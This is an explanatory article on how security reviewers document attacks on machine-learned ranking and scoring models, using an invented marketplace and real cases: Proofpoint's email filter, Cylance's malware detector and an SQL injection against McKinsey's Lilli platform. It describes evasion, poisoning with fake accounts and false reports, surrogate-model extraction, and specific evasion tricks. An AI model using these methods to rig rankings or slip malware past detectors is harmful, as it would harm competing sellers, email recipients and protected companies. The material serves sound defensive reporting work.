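# Documenting attacks on machine-learned ranking and scoring models: attack path, consequence and remediation

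## What counts as an attack on a ranking or scoring model when nothing is broken into?

A scoring model is trained on data to give each item or person a number, such as the probability that a payment is fraudulent. A ranking model is a scoring model whose numbers are used to put items in order. Search engines, social media feeds and online shops use ranking models to decide what people see first. Spam filters, malware detectors and lenders use scoring models to trigger an action when the number passes a set value, called the threshold. The action might be blocking a message or refusing a loan.

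People whose messages, listings or applications are scored often want a different score. Some break into a computer and edit a database, a kind of attack security teams have long experience with. Others use only what the system offers everyone, such as rewording a message, clicking a link or pressing the report button. In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, a Microsoft guide for security reviews, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) observe that many attacks on machine learning begin with legitimate access to the interface through which users query a model. They call some of this access "inappropriate" and acknowledge a gray area. A reviewer who wants to report such an attack has to work within that gray area, and needs to know how the system produces a score before judging whether someone has tampered with it.

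### From signal to score and back

X, the social network that was once Twitter, offers an unusually full public view of a ranking system. It released the code of its "For You" feed in January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported, and the documentation by X (2026) sets out the steps. When someone opens the feed, the system fetches raw signals about that person, chiefly which posts they liked, answered or shared. It gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the person follows and some from a search across the whole network, and drops duplicates, old posts and posts from blocked accounts. A neural network then predicts, for each remaining post, how likely this person is to take each of fifteen actions. The score is a weighted sum:

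score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. The system makes a few adjustments, for instance against several posts by one author, then sorts the posts by score, keeps the top ones and filters them for spam and violent material.

Most descriptions of such systems include another step, which turns the raw signals into features, the measurements the model receives. X says it has removed all its hand-made features, but eBay's search ranking still uses them. *Progressive Refinement of E-commerce Search Ranking Based on Short-Term Activities* (Sheng, Muthiah and colleagues, 2025) describes several. One measures how closely a listing's title resembles the title of the last item the buyer clicked. In a two-week live test, adding that feature raised the mean reciprocal rank of sold items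 (1 divided by the sold item's position, averaged over searches) by 1.30%. The seller writes the listing's title, and so partly controls the feature's value.

The users' response then becomes training data. eBay trains its rankers on two weeks of search logs, in which a sold item counts for more than one that nobody touched. *KuaiSearch* (2026), a public dataset of shopping searches, reproduces this arrangement for research, where researchers train models on all the earlier days and test them on the last one. Since people look at the top of a list first, an item that rises collects more clicks, and unless the operator corrects for position, those clicks help to keep it there. A threshold can bias the data in a similar way, because a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

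An item's rank can also change while its score stays the same. Traditional ranking models score each item independently, according to *Learning to Comparison-Shop* (2025), which describes Airbnb's search, and X deliberately prevents candidate posts from influencing one another's scores. In these systems, an item still rises when the one above falls below it. Airbnb's newer model compares items with each other, so a competitor's edit may also change an item's score.

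### Where an outsider can reach in

Someone who submits an item to a trained model can attack it without breaking in, by changing the item so that the model scores it wrongly. This is called evasion, and it leaves the model unchanged. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 that someone had altered to deceive it. The alterations were made by crude methods (cropping, masking and blurring) rather than the mathematical optimisation common in the research literature.

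Attackers can also manipulate user signals. According to an archived help page of Etsy, the crafts marketplace, a click, favorite or purchase after a search adds to a listing's quality score, and new listings start with a neutral score. Anyone with an account can send such signals. Poisoning means changing the data or user signals from which a model learns. Vassilev and colleagues report that attackers sent millions of emails to shift what Gmail's spam filter had learned, and that others fed a virus-sharing service slightly varied samples of one ransomware family until the service misclassified it. Poisoning can also hurt a third party. Marshall and colleagues give the example of submitting a company's antivirus program as malware so that detectors remove it from customers' machines. A false click may serve as a live feature, a later training example, or both. The reviewer has to find out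 which, because a live feature can change the score within minutes, while a training example has no effect until the next training run.

Research on recommender systems, the models that suggest products or films, usually measures the effort of a poisoning attack by the number of accounts it needs. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) limits how many fake profiles the attacker can create and how many items each profile can interact with. The attacker may aim to promote one item or to make recommendations worse for everyone. *Spattack* (2025) describes promoting a single item as stealthier and more harmful in practice, since it may go unnoticed.

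With enough of the scores, labels or positions that a system shows, an attacker can build a surrogate model, a copy that imitates the target. In a companion guide on triage, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) describe this as recreating the model "by legitimately querying it", and note that a copy helps people get past spam and malware filters. Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that exact extraction is impossible, but a model that behaves similarly is often enough. The attacker designs an input that fools the copy, then sends it to the original. Researchers evaded Proofpoint's email protection this way. For recommender systems, *LLM4MEA* (2025) mentions a method that reached high accuracy with less than a tenth of the raw data, though it relied on users' interaction histories. Building a surrogate does not change any score, but it lets the attacker experiment offline, so the operator's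 logs may contain no trace of the trials.

How far an attack can go depends on the attacker's access and knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish six capabilities: control over training data, the model, the inputs at the time of use, the labels of training examples, and the source code, as well as query access. An outsider who keeps to permitted use cannot control the model or its code, but controls their own item, contributes a share of the training data and can send as many queries as the site allows. Every user also supplies a few labels, because the label, the answer a model learns to predict, is often a click or a sale in ranking.

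An attacker's knowledge of the model ranges from white-box, meaning everything, to black-box, meaning little or nothing, where the attacker works through interfaces "readily available for normal use". Gray-box covers the range between, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its parameters. X moved outsiders into the gray-box range in May 2026, when it released a small pre-trained version of its ranking model, about three gigabytes, that anyone can run. When Twitter published an earlier formula, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* warned of the risk of gaming but noted that platforms change their weights often, so this kind of knowledge goes out of date. Published attacks can also overstate what an attacker would know. *Spattack* criticizes several earlier studies for giving the attacker the complete history of user interactions, which few real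 attackers would have.

### A marketplace with five blankets

Consider an invented marketplace. A buyer searches for "wool blanket" and five listings appear, each from a different seller. For each listing the ranking model predicts the probabilities of a click, a purchase and a report to the moderators, and the site computes

score = 1 × P(click) + 10 × P(purchase) − 20 × P(report)

| Listing | P(click) | P(purchase) | P(report) | Score | Position |
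|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.14 | 0.024 | 0.001 | 0.36 | 1 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.022 | 0.001 | 0.32 | 2 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.28 | 3 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.24 | 4 |
| E | 0.09 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.21 | 5 |

A listing with a score of 0.30 or more also gets a free place on the home page. Every Sunday night the operator retrains the model on the previous fourteen days of logs. Sellers can look up their positions but not their scores. The terms of use forbid using misleading keywords, opening several accounts, and recruiting others to click, buy or report. The engineers also have their own written rule that sellers must not be able to push down each other's listings and that accounts one person controls must not count as multiple buyers.

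Seller D wants third place. Any account on the site can edit its own listing's title, price and photographs, search, click, report listings, and check a listing's position after each change. If listing C receives enough reports, the retrained model might raise C's predicted probability of a report from 0.002 to 0.005. C's score would then drop to 0.22, and D would take third place with its own score unchanged. Alternatively, a run of clicks might raise D's predicted click probability from 0.10 to 0.16. D would then score 0.30, which would put it above C and onto the home page. In both cases, the database holds only what users actually sent.

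### Four explanations for the same rise

D's third-place ranking on Monday morning may simply be a model error. Ranking models make many mistakes without any attacker. The research models in *KuaiSearch* scored between 0.619 and 0.626 on a measure for which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means that if one item is picked at random from those a user clicked and another from those a user passed over, such a model ranks the clicked item higher about 62 times in 100. Production systems may do better, but a listing that ranks too high is still weak evidence of an attack. Vassilev and colleagues leave ordinary inaccuracy out of their taxonomy, and the Microsoft triage guide covers only intentional behavior.

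Or seller D may have followed the marketplace's own advice. eBay's *Get your listings found in search* advises sellers to use the words buyers search for, set a competitive price, and add good photographs and cheap postage. Another eBay seller guide describes learning how the ranking works in order to "push your ranking up". Trying to influence the score is therefore not a sign of an attack. If D cut the price and took better pictures, the score rose because buyers are now more likely to want the blanket.

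Conduct becomes abuse when it breaks the terms of use. eBay's *Search manipulation policy* prohibits popular keywords unrelated to the item, and its *Feedback manipulation policy* prohibits registering several accounts to raise a feedback score. Both rules apply to conduct, so if seller D writes "cashmere" in the title of a wool blanket, D has broken the terms even if the model ignores the word and the listing stays fourth.

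A security policy is the stated or implied rule about what users must not be able to make the system do. One act often breaks both the terms and the security policy, as when D clicks from twelve accounts and the model learns from the clicks as if they came from twelve buyers. Less obviously, an act can break the policy without breaking the terms. Suppose D sincerely dislikes C's photographs and reports them every day from a single account. The terms set no limit on reports, so D has not broken them. But if the system counts each report separately and C's listing drops in the ranking, one seller has pushed down another's listing, which must be impossible under the security policy.

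The ranking looks the same in all these cases, so the reviewer needs other evidence. From logs, the reviewer can learn whether anyone acted before the rise, and sometimes which accounts belong to one person. The operator has to say what the score is supposed to measure, since without that nobody can tell whether an offer has improved or has only been made to look better. The reviewer also needs the terms of use as they stood on the day; eBay reworded its feedback policy in October 2025 to make clear that any incentive for positive feedback is forbidden. The security policy is usually the hardest to find. If nobody has written it down, the reviewer has to state the implied rule and point to evidence for it, such as a filter that the operator built to discount repeated reports.

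### Two definitions of a vulnerability

Whether the weakness behind D's rise counts as a vulnerability depends partly on the definition. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program runs the public catalogue that gives known vulnerabilities an identifier. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, give two definitions. Under the first, a vulnerability is a weakness in a product that someone can exploit, "causing a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability". The second is broader and covers any condition or behavior of a system that allows "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". It matches the wording of CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of reported flaws.

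The narrower idea is the more familiar one. Microsoft's *Definition of a Security Vulnerability* still uses an older CVE text that places the weakness in "computational logic (e.g., code)". Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, integrity means that nobody alters data or functions without authority, and availability means that the service works for those entitled to it. Seller D did no harm in these senses, because D read no secrets, the records of the reports are accurate, and the site stayed up. But Vassilev and colleagues use "integrity violation" for any deliberate interference that makes a model fail its intended objectives and produce the predictions an attacker wants, which would include the false reports against C. Two reviewers applying the same definition to the blanket case can therefore disagree about whether integrity was harmed.

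CERT/CC's definition avoids the dispute over integrity. It also allows for causes other than faulty code, such as design decisions. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) adopts it for machine learning. Counting every report equally is a design decision, and the code that does so may have no faults. The definition does not require intent either, so D's sincere daily reports can expose a vulnerability as well as malicious ones can. However, whether something counts as a vulnerability then depends on the policy, and an implicit policy is open to dispute, as a contested CVE entry about coordinated blocking and reporting on Twitter later showed.

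CERT/CC also distinguishes vulnerabilities from incidents. An incident is an actual or attempted violation of a security policy, and it need not involve a vulnerability. If seller D recruits twelve accounts and the marketplace discards their clicks before the Sunday training run, an incident has occurred even though the attempt did not affect the ranking.

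## What does a conventional security finding prove, and which parts fail for a learned model?

A finding describes one security problem, with its evidence, its consequence and a recommended fix. The engineers who receive it usually did not watch the test, so it must include enough detail for them to confirm the problem themselves. OWASP, a software security nonprofit, publishes a guide to testing websites. Its chapter *Reporting* suggests that findings give the technical team everything it needs to understand, replicate and resolve the vulnerability. That includes how easy the attack is, what access it requires, what damage it does and detailed steps for the repair.

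The older *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers what counts as proof in more detail. It explains that a vulnerability scanner checks only whether a flaw might exist, whereas a penetration tester, who attacks a system with the owner's permission, exploits the flaw to confirm that it does. Testers should log the time, tool, command and machines at both ends for each step. They should then rule out false positives, look for the root cause and recommend a mitigation for every finding. After the owner makes the change, someone tests again. Together these steps produce an evidence chain, a set of linked proofs connecting the affected component to the cause, the harm and the tested fix.

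### A database injection, link by link

Programs query most databases in a language called SQL. In an SQL injection, an attacker enters SQL commands where a program expects an ordinary value, such as a search term, and the program passes them to the database, which runs them. *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, by the security company CodeWall, describes an attack from February 2026. CodeWall pointed an automated agent at Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consulting firm McKinsey, and within two hours the agent could read and write the whole production database. The account comes from CodeWall itself, which sells this kind of testing, but it is detailed enough to show what each step of the attack contributed.

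The affected component was an endpoint (an address at which a program accepts requests) that stored employees' search queries in the database. A report on ordinary software would also give the version, typically in a form that Spring and colleagues quote, "versions 3.2.9 and earlier are vulnerable". Nobody outside McKinsey installs Lilli, so the report has to give the date of the test instead. The preconditions were easy to meet, since CodeWall's agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, and 22 of them, including this one, required no login.

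The steps to reproduce depend on how the code built its SQL query. Requests to Lilli paired field names with values, and the code handled the values safely but pasted the field names straight into the query. The agent noticed its own field names in the database's error messages. It then sent fifteen variations, learning more about the query from each error, until it received live data. According to CodeWall, OWASP's scanner ZAP had missed the flaw. This illustrates why NIST distinguishes scanning from exploitation.

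The artefact, or the tester's proof, was the first real employee identifier. An outsider with no login had no permitted way to get it, so receiving it showed that the database had run a query that should have been blocked. McKinsey could look for the same event in its own logs, as a line with a malformed field name. The root cause was the code that joined field names to the query. An engineer who reads that code can predict which other requests will work.

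Even a conventional finding can prove a flaw and leave the size of the harm in dispute. Impact is the least settled part of this case. CodeWall counted 46.5 million chat messages and 57,000 user accounts that an intruder could have reached, but says it limited its own access to what verification required. According to ig.technology, McKinsey said that the underlying files were stored elsewhere and that an outside forensics firm had found no evidence that anyone compromised client data.

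McKinsey closed all the open endpoints on 2 March, the day after CodeWall's first email, and CodeWall marks the change as verified. CodeWall does not say what McKinsey did about the query code, where the usual fix is to accept only field names from a fixed list. Under NIST's guide, a retest to verify a fix must be "a mirror copy of the original test". If the request that returned data before the fix now returns nothing, and little else has changed, the fix has closed that path.

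### The same links for seller D

Suppose a reviewer documents an attack from the invented marketplace in the same form. Seller D's false reports lower listing C's score from 0.28 to 0.22 and give D third place.

The logs record the account, listing and time of every report against C, and each entry looks like one from an honest buyer. Software that searches logs for requests that should have failed will find none. The only sign of D's campaign may be a pattern across entries, such as twelve accounts that opened on the same afternoon and report only C. The reviewer's own log also matters more than usual, because without it nobody could pick out the test reports afterwards. NIST recommends keeping such a log partly so that the organization can tell testers from real adversaries.

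The reviewer also has no equivalent of the employee identifier. They can show that D stood fourth on Saturday and third on Monday, but any visitor could have seen that, and D's price may have dropped. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, compare how software and machine-learning flaws are reported, and attribute this difficulty to the models, which "lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states". Lilli's database either gave a stranger data or refused, whereas 0.22 is as valid a score for listing C as 0.28, and the site applied its formula correctly both times.

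That description is slightly too strong for a system with a threshold. A listing that reaches 0.30 gets a place on the home page, whether false clicks or better photographs raised its score. Crossing the threshold shows that a decision changed, but not why. The reviewer therefore has to define success before the test, for instance as D ranking above C in the first search after retraining. They also need a control run, which takes the same measurement without the attack, perhaps on similar listings that nobody reported. OWASP's *AI security testing* similarly warns that a tester who never checked that an AI agent's safeguard works under normal conditions cannot tell whether an attack broke it.

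Attacks on a learned model still have preconditions, but these become quantities. CodeWall's agent needed one reachable endpoint. Seller D needs a certain number of accounts and reports before a certain Sunday, and that number may depend on how many honest buyers complained about C in the same fortnight. Cattell and colleagues make a similar point about the surrogate attack on Proofpoint's email protection, where building a good enough copy of the model takes many positive and negative examples with their scores. A report that omits such numbers can understate how much an attack requires.

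The root cause is harder to identify in a learned model. An engineer could point to the code in Lilli that joined the field names, but no such line explains C's fall. D's reports went into two weeks of logs, and training on those logs mixed the reports' effect with that of everyone else's behavior in the model's learned weights, which are separate from the fixed 1, 10 and −20 in the scoring formula. Spring and colleagues wrote in 2020 that researchers could not isolate the root causes of vulnerabilities in trained models, meaning they did not know which lines of code to change or which other algorithm to use. Cattell and colleagues add that such models' predictions come without a causal explanation, so it is difficult even to check whether a behavior violates the model's purpose.

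Part of the cause may still be easy to find. The marketplace treats twelve reports from one person's accounts as twelve independent complaints, and an engineer can locate that rule in the software that prepares the training data. To test whether the reports lowered C's score, the operator can retrain the model on the same logs without them. If the score returns to about 0.28, the reports caused the fall, even though nobody can name the weights responsible. Training usually involves some randomness, so the operator may have to train both versions several times. An outside reviewer, who has neither the logs nor the training code, cannot run this test.

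C's seller has lost a ranking position and probably some sales, but nobody has lost any data, so the reviewer has to measure the seller's loss instead of counting exposed records.

Cattell and colleagues list retraining a model, modifying its architecture and redefining its purpose as possible ways to patch it. All three are harder to inspect than a changed line of code. Spring and colleagues cite CVE-2019-8760, an official record of such a repair to Apple's Face ID. Apple described the fix as "improving Face ID machine learning models" but had released no details when Spring and colleagues wrote, so an outsider could not tell what had changed in the models or how much protection the change gave.

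### One missed email

Cattell and colleagues use a spam filter to show that a single wrong score proves little when users expect some errors. A report of one missed spam email is of little use, because the vendor would often make at most a minor update to the training data. Even thousands of missed emails might not significantly affect the vendor's code or procedures. A report becomes valuable when it describes an easily repeated way to evade the filter. The vendor may then have to change how the filter works, a change that scheduled retraining would not make.

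One of their examples of a vendor's stated goals is a malware detector with a false negative rate of 0.1, meaning that it misses one malicious file in ten. Given 1,000 malicious files, this detector misses about 100 even if nobody has altered them to avoid detection. A reviewer who sends the vendor ten of those 100 has only shown it misses that it already expected. Now suppose, with invented numbers, that the reviewer makes the same alteration to all 1,000 files, checks that they still do their damage, and finds that the detector misses 600. The alteration has raised the miss rate from 10% to 60%, and anyone who knows how to make it can try it on their own files. If the difference were smaller, the reviewer would need a statistical test to rule out chance.

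OWASP's AI guidance also recommends that findings about AI agents include the observed reproduction rate, because an agent's behavior varies from run to run and a single pass or fail can mislead. A scoring model usually gives the same input the same score until someone retrains it, so the rate has to come from testing many different files rather than resending one.

The spam-filter argument is an illustration rather than a study of actual reports, and it may undervalue a large collection of errors. If most of the thousands of missed emails contain the same invisible characters, a reviewer can add those characters to other messages the filter caught and check whether they now pass. If they do, the errors have revealed a repeatable way to evade the filter. Cattell and colleagues themselves allow that some errors are unacceptable even once. OWASP notes that one evasion input may be enough for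 unacceptable harm in some uses, while others take a whole class of them. A single missed ransomware file can lock a company's computers, which is far worse than the few seconds wasted by a spam message.

Spring and colleagues suggest that the acceptable rates of false positives and false negatives might serve as a classifier's security policy, which an attacker violates by presenting inputs that would otherwise be rare. For example, a detector that misses one file in ten on ordinary traffic may be within its policy, but it will miss every file from an attacker who sends only the kind it fails to detect. Spring and colleagues concede that security analysts may find a policy stated in probabilities hard to reason about.

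Such evidence is easier to dispute than a stolen record. Cattell and colleagues discuss this problem using Facebook's models for hate speech, spam and harassment. Someone could collect damning examples from mistakes the system makes at its normal rate, and Facebook could reject a valid report on statistical grounds that nobody outside the company can verify. Cattell and colleagues propose an independent panel to settle these disputes. Without one, a reviewer can at least state how they chose the examples and include the attempts that failed.

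### When the model changes every Sunday

A finding about a learned model should also identify which model the reviewer attacked. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted the people who receive the reports. Developers told them that to fix a flaw effectively, they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and where the user was. Most of the reporting forms collect only the model's name or leave the other details to free text. The survey mainly concerns general-purpose systems such as chatbots, but the marketplace has the same problem if its app and website rank listings with different models.

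Even if the form had a version field, the reporter often could not fill it in. Users cannot see versions of a hosted model, as Cattell and colleagues note, and many operators retrain continuously. A reviewer who tests the marketplace on Saturday and again on Monday has tested two models. From outside, they can record exact times and repeat a fixed set of unrelated searches alongside the attack. If positions shift across the whole set at once, the operator has probably changed the model. The operator can record the version directly by storing a model identifier with every score. OWASP's web guide includes a sample disclaimer that calls the work a "point in time" assessment, and with weekly retraining the assessment covers the current model for a week at most.

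Retraining also undermines the conventional retest. Cattell and colleagues observe that once a vendor has fixed a model, the problem is no longer reproducible. A failed retest is good evidence for a fix when the rest of the system has stayed much the same, as when a repeated injection fails on Lilli. Suppose instead that the marketplace now counts only one report per household and retrains its model. The reviewer repeats the campaign and C keeps third place. The new rule may have worked, or C may have sold so well that week that the old campaign would have failed too. The reviewer cannot find out by running the original demonstration again, because the model on which the attack succeeded no longer exists.

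The operator can avoid this by saving the old model, its training data and the reviewer's inputs before changing anything. Cattell and colleagues recommend that vendors keep the samples from every accepted report and recheck them periodically, since a problem absent from one version may return in a later one.

Hidden versions and lost demonstrations also occur outside machine learning. After McKinsey closed the endpoints, no outsider could repeat CodeWall's injection, and Cattell and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with hosted software in general. But McKinsey could restore the old code on a test machine and repeat the attack there, while the marketplace would also need the old weights and two weeks of logs. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of 264 AI vendors' disclosure policies, calls it an open question whether AI vulnerabilities are distinct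 from traditional software flaws. The answer seems to vary from link to link, since the problem with versions comes largely from hosting, while the missing exploited state and the untraceable cause come from learning.

### What still works unchanged

Proving the injection in Lilli, an AI platform, took no new kind of evidence. Rajat Rai, a security director at the sports platform Dream11, commented in The Stack, "This wasn't an AI vulnerability at its core." Cattell and colleagues call such cases infrastructure reports and cite CVE entries for NumPy, TensorFlow and PyTorch, libraries on which many models run. They separate these from model design failures, in which someone manipulates samples to change the model's output, and from reports of ordinary or systematic errors. An SQL injection that let seller D edit C's price would be an infrastructure problem, whereas D's campaign of false reports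 is closer to a design failure.

Spring and colleagues say that existing procedures handle flaws in machine-learning libraries well, such as a TensorFlow bug that let a program write past the memory set aside for it. OWASP treats conventional penetration testing as a separate strategy, alongside attacks on the model and checks of its performance.

Access control remains just as testable for a learned model. Lilli's database also held its system prompts, the standing instructions that govern how the AI answers. CodeWall says an attacker could have rewritten them with a single request. That would have changed the answers McKinsey's consultants received, but the proof would still have been conventional, because it would show that someone without permission wrote to a stored record. The same applies if a seller gains access to the marketplace's model file or edits its logs. A reviewer should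 rule out this kind of access before attributing a strange ranking to what the model learned.

NIST lists file integrity checking among its techniques for reviewing a system. The operator computes a hash, a short value derived from the file's entire contents, when approving a model and again before loading it. If anyone has altered the weights in between, the two values will differ. The operator can protect archived training data and stored prompts in the same way, though CodeWall observes that prompts rarely have any integrity monitoring. The operator should also check the benchmark data used to measure a model's quality. Spring and colleagues describe an attacker who tampers with this data so that a healthy model appears to be getting worse and its owner wastes money on retraining.

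A hash check will not detect seller D's attack, because the false reports arrived through the ordinary reporting button and the archived logs still match their hash. The model's hash doesn't help either, since a new model on Sunday is supposed to have a new hash. OWASP addresses this problem through performance validation, in which the operator runs the model on inputs with known desired outputs to see whether poisoning has changed its behavior. An average over thousands of searches could easily hide one blanket's drop in the ranking, so the test set should include listings that somebody has a reason to promote or push down.

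### Substitutes for the failed links

The reviewer can keep the order of the conventional chain and replace the evidence at each link that fails.

| Link | Conventional evidence | Why it fails for a learned model | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected version | A version number | The operator hides versions and retrains often | The operator's model identifier, or exact test times and results for a fixed set of searches |
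| Preconditions | A reachable endpoint and the login it requires | Any account may qualify | The number of accounts, queries and days, and what the attacker had to know |
| Steps to reproduce | A request that returns protected data | One wrong score may be an ordinary error | A recipe that works on fresh items |
| Log entry | A request that should have failed | The site permits every request | A pattern across accounts and times, with the reviewer's own log to identify test requests |
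| Artefact | A stolen file or record | Scores before and after the attack are equally valid outputs | A success rate against a control run, with success defined beforehand |
| Root cause | A line of code | The cause is spread over data and weights | Retraining without the suspect data, and the design rule that let those data count |
| Impact | A count of exposed records | No data leave the system | The decisions or exposure that changed, and for whom |
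| Patch | The changed code | New weights do not reveal what the operator repaired | A description of the changed rule, data or model, with results from before and after |
| Retest | The original request, which now fails | The old model is gone, and the attack may fail for unrelated reasons | The saved model, data and inputs, with the attack and its control run on old and new versions |

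## How is the attack path written down?

An attack path is the ordered list of steps from what an attacker can do to the decision that changes. In CodeWall's attack on McKinsey's platform, one request returned an employee's record, so a single exchange covered most of the path. An attack on a scoring model can fail at more steps. Seller D's false reports may enter the logs without changing listing C's score, or they may lower the score without moving C out of third place. So the reviewer records each step separately, with its own evidence.

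| Step | What to record | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Access and knowledge | What the attacker may do, and what they know about the model | The type of account, the public documentation, any scores or files within reach |
| Signal changed | The words, clicks, reports or file contents that the attacker alters | The item before and after, or the reviewer's log of test actions |
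| Feature affected | The measurement that the model takes from that signal | The feature's value in the operator's logs, or the code that computes it |
| Score moved | The score before and after, and its scale | Both scores from the target system, with a control run |
| Threshold or rank crossed | The value or position at which the item's treatment changes | The threshold setting, or dated search results |
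| Action taken | What the system then does | A delivered email, a file that runs, a listing on the home page |
| Party affected | Who gains and who loses | Sales, exposure or damage, for named groups |
| Budget | Accounts, queries, money and time | The reviewer's own records, including failed attempts |

If the attack works through retraining, the third step names the training examples that the attacker added instead of a feature.

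The reviewer marks each step as observed, inferred or assumed. A step is observed if someone recorded it on the target system, inferred if it follows from recorded facts by reasoning the reviewer can state, and assumed if the path needs it but nobody has evidence for it. A result observed on a surrogate model counts as at most inferred for the target system.

Whether a step is marked as observed, inferred or assumed depends on who documents the attack. Suppose an outside reviewer repeats D's campaign with the marketplace's permission. The reviewer can mark the reports they sent as observed, along with D's listing ranking above C's on Monday. The fall in C's score is inferred, because sellers cannot see scores and D's score may have risen instead. C's lost sales are assumed until someone measures them. The operator can read both scores in its logs, so it can mark the fall in C's score as observed.

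An attacker's access can also grow during an attack. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) distinguish seven types of attacker by access and knowledge, and note that a realistic attacker may start as one type and gain the access of another. The first row should therefore separate what the attacker had at the start from what they obtained later. The budget should also separate the resources needed to discover the attack from those needed to repeat it, because the two can differ greatly.

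### What a MITRE ATLAS label records

*ATLAS* (2020) is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the US nonprofit MITRE, which still updates it. It describes attacks by tactic and technique. A tactic is the attacker's aim at one step, such as learning about the target, and the July 2026 release lists 16. A technique is a way of achieving that aim and has an identifier, such as AML.T0015 for evading a model. Case studies list the techniques in order and briefly describe what happened at each step.

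In *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, Pearce and Landers (2019) released Proof Pudding, code for attacking the email scoring system of the security company Proofpoint. A MITRE case study divides the attack into five steps. The researchers discovered that Proofpoint left scores in email headers, the technical lines that mail programs usually hide. They sent many emails through the system and collected the scores. They then trained a neural network to predict one of these scores, called mlxlogscore, from the words in a message. They used this surrogate model to look for influential words offline, and found that "asset" and "calculation" scored well while "software" and "unsub" scored badly. Finally, they wrote malicious emails that received better scores from the real system.

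These labels give more detail about the preparation than the effect. Four of the five steps describe how the researchers got the scores and used the copy. The last step has only one label, AML.T0015, which covers a better score, a crossed threshold and a delivered email, even though each needs its own proof.

The tactic attached to AML.T0015 also varies from case to case. MITRE lists the technique under "Impact" for Proofpoint, under "Defense Evasion" for the antivirus maker Cylance, and under "Initial Access" for a case where two people fooled the face recognition of Shanghai's tax office. The Shanghai record includes a loss of $77 million, which the pair collected by fraud. The Proofpoint and Cylance records include no comparable loss, but a reader could not learn this from the technique label alone.

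MITRE gives some indication of how strong the evidence is. It classes each case as an exercise or an incident, and both Proofpoint and Cylance are exercises, so neither record shows that criminals used the attack. Each technique also has a maturity rating: feasible, demonstrated or realized. But the rating applies to the technique in general, so a technique that criminals have used against one company's filter may still fail against the marketplace's ranking model.

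In July 2026, MITRE added guidance asking testers to provide some of the missing detail. Under this guidance, they should measure the effect on the AI component separately from the effect on the whole system.

### Proof Pudding

NIST's public vulnerability entry, *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), describes the same attack on Proofpoint Email Protection up to 8 September 2019. Proofpoint answered in *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020). The path below comes from these two documents and MITRE's record.

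| Step | What the sources report | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Access and knowledge | Anyone could send email, and some replies carried scores in their headers | Observed; Proofpoint confirms the leak |
| Signal changed | The words of an email | Observed |
| Feature affected | The weight that Proofpoint's model gives to those words | Inferred from the surrogate model |
| Score moved | A better mlxlogscore, which runs from about 1 to 999, with higher values for safer mail | Observed by the researchers; MITRE gives no before-and-after values |
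| Threshold crossed | The email passes as legitimate | Inferred by MITRE, disputed by Proofpoint |
| Action taken | The email reaches the inbox | Assumed |
| Party affected | The people who receive it | Assumed |
| Budget | "Many emails"; no figures for accounts, money or time | Incomplete |

The weakest step in the attack path is from a better score to an email that passes the spam threshold. NIST's entry describes delivering malicious email only as the attacker's goal, while MITRE concludes from the better scores that the researchers bypassed the system. Proofpoint objects that mlxlogscore is an interim score, which the product does not use directly to block spam. The researchers chose it because it correlated with the product's other scores, so an effect on the final verdict is plausible, but a message could get a better mlxlogscore and still end up in the spam folder.

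Proofpoint has an interest in playing the attack down, and "not used directly" leaves room for an indirect effect. The company adds that it updates its spam rules every five minutes and that most customers also run a newer engine that adjusts its scoring to each recipient in real time. Someone could have settled the question by sending the same message with and without the favorable words through a normally configured installation and recording where each copy went.

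The leak is much better established. Scores reached outsiders in bounce messages, the automatic replies to email for addresses that do not exist. Proofpoint rated the problem 3.7 out of 10. It advised customers to reject such email before it could produce a bounce, and gave them the option to remove the score header. These changes are mitigations because they make it harder to collect scores for a new surrogate model but do not change how the filter weighs words. An attacker who already has a good copy can keep using it until Proofpoint's model diverges from it.

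Another catalogue entry, AVID's *ProofPoint Evasion* (2023), repeats MITRE's description of the case. A reviewer who cites both has still cited only one account.

### Cylance and the video game

Cylance, a subsidiary of BlackBerry, sold antivirus software that used a neural network to judge whether a file was malicious. *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how researchers at Skylight Cyber, an Australian security company, got known malware past the software. One of their test files was a slightly modified copy of Mimikatz, a tool for stealing passwords.

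| Step | What the sources report | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Access and knowledge | A copy of the product, from which the researchers extracted the model and its scoring function | Observed |
| Signal changed | Text from the game Rocket League, added to the end of a malicious file | Observed |
| Feature affected | Those of the model's 7,000 features that depend on text inside the file | Observed in the code |
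| Score moved | Mimikatz rose from −852 to +999, on a scale from −1000 (malicious) to +1000 (benign) | Observed |
| Threshold crossed | The product marked 88.54% of 384 malicious files as benign | Observed |
| Action taken | Altered hacking tools ran on machines protected by Cylance | Observed for some files, inferred for the rest |
| Party affected | Cylance's customers | Assumed |
| Budget | The product, the game and about 60 kilobytes of added text per copy; no figure for research time | Partly observed |

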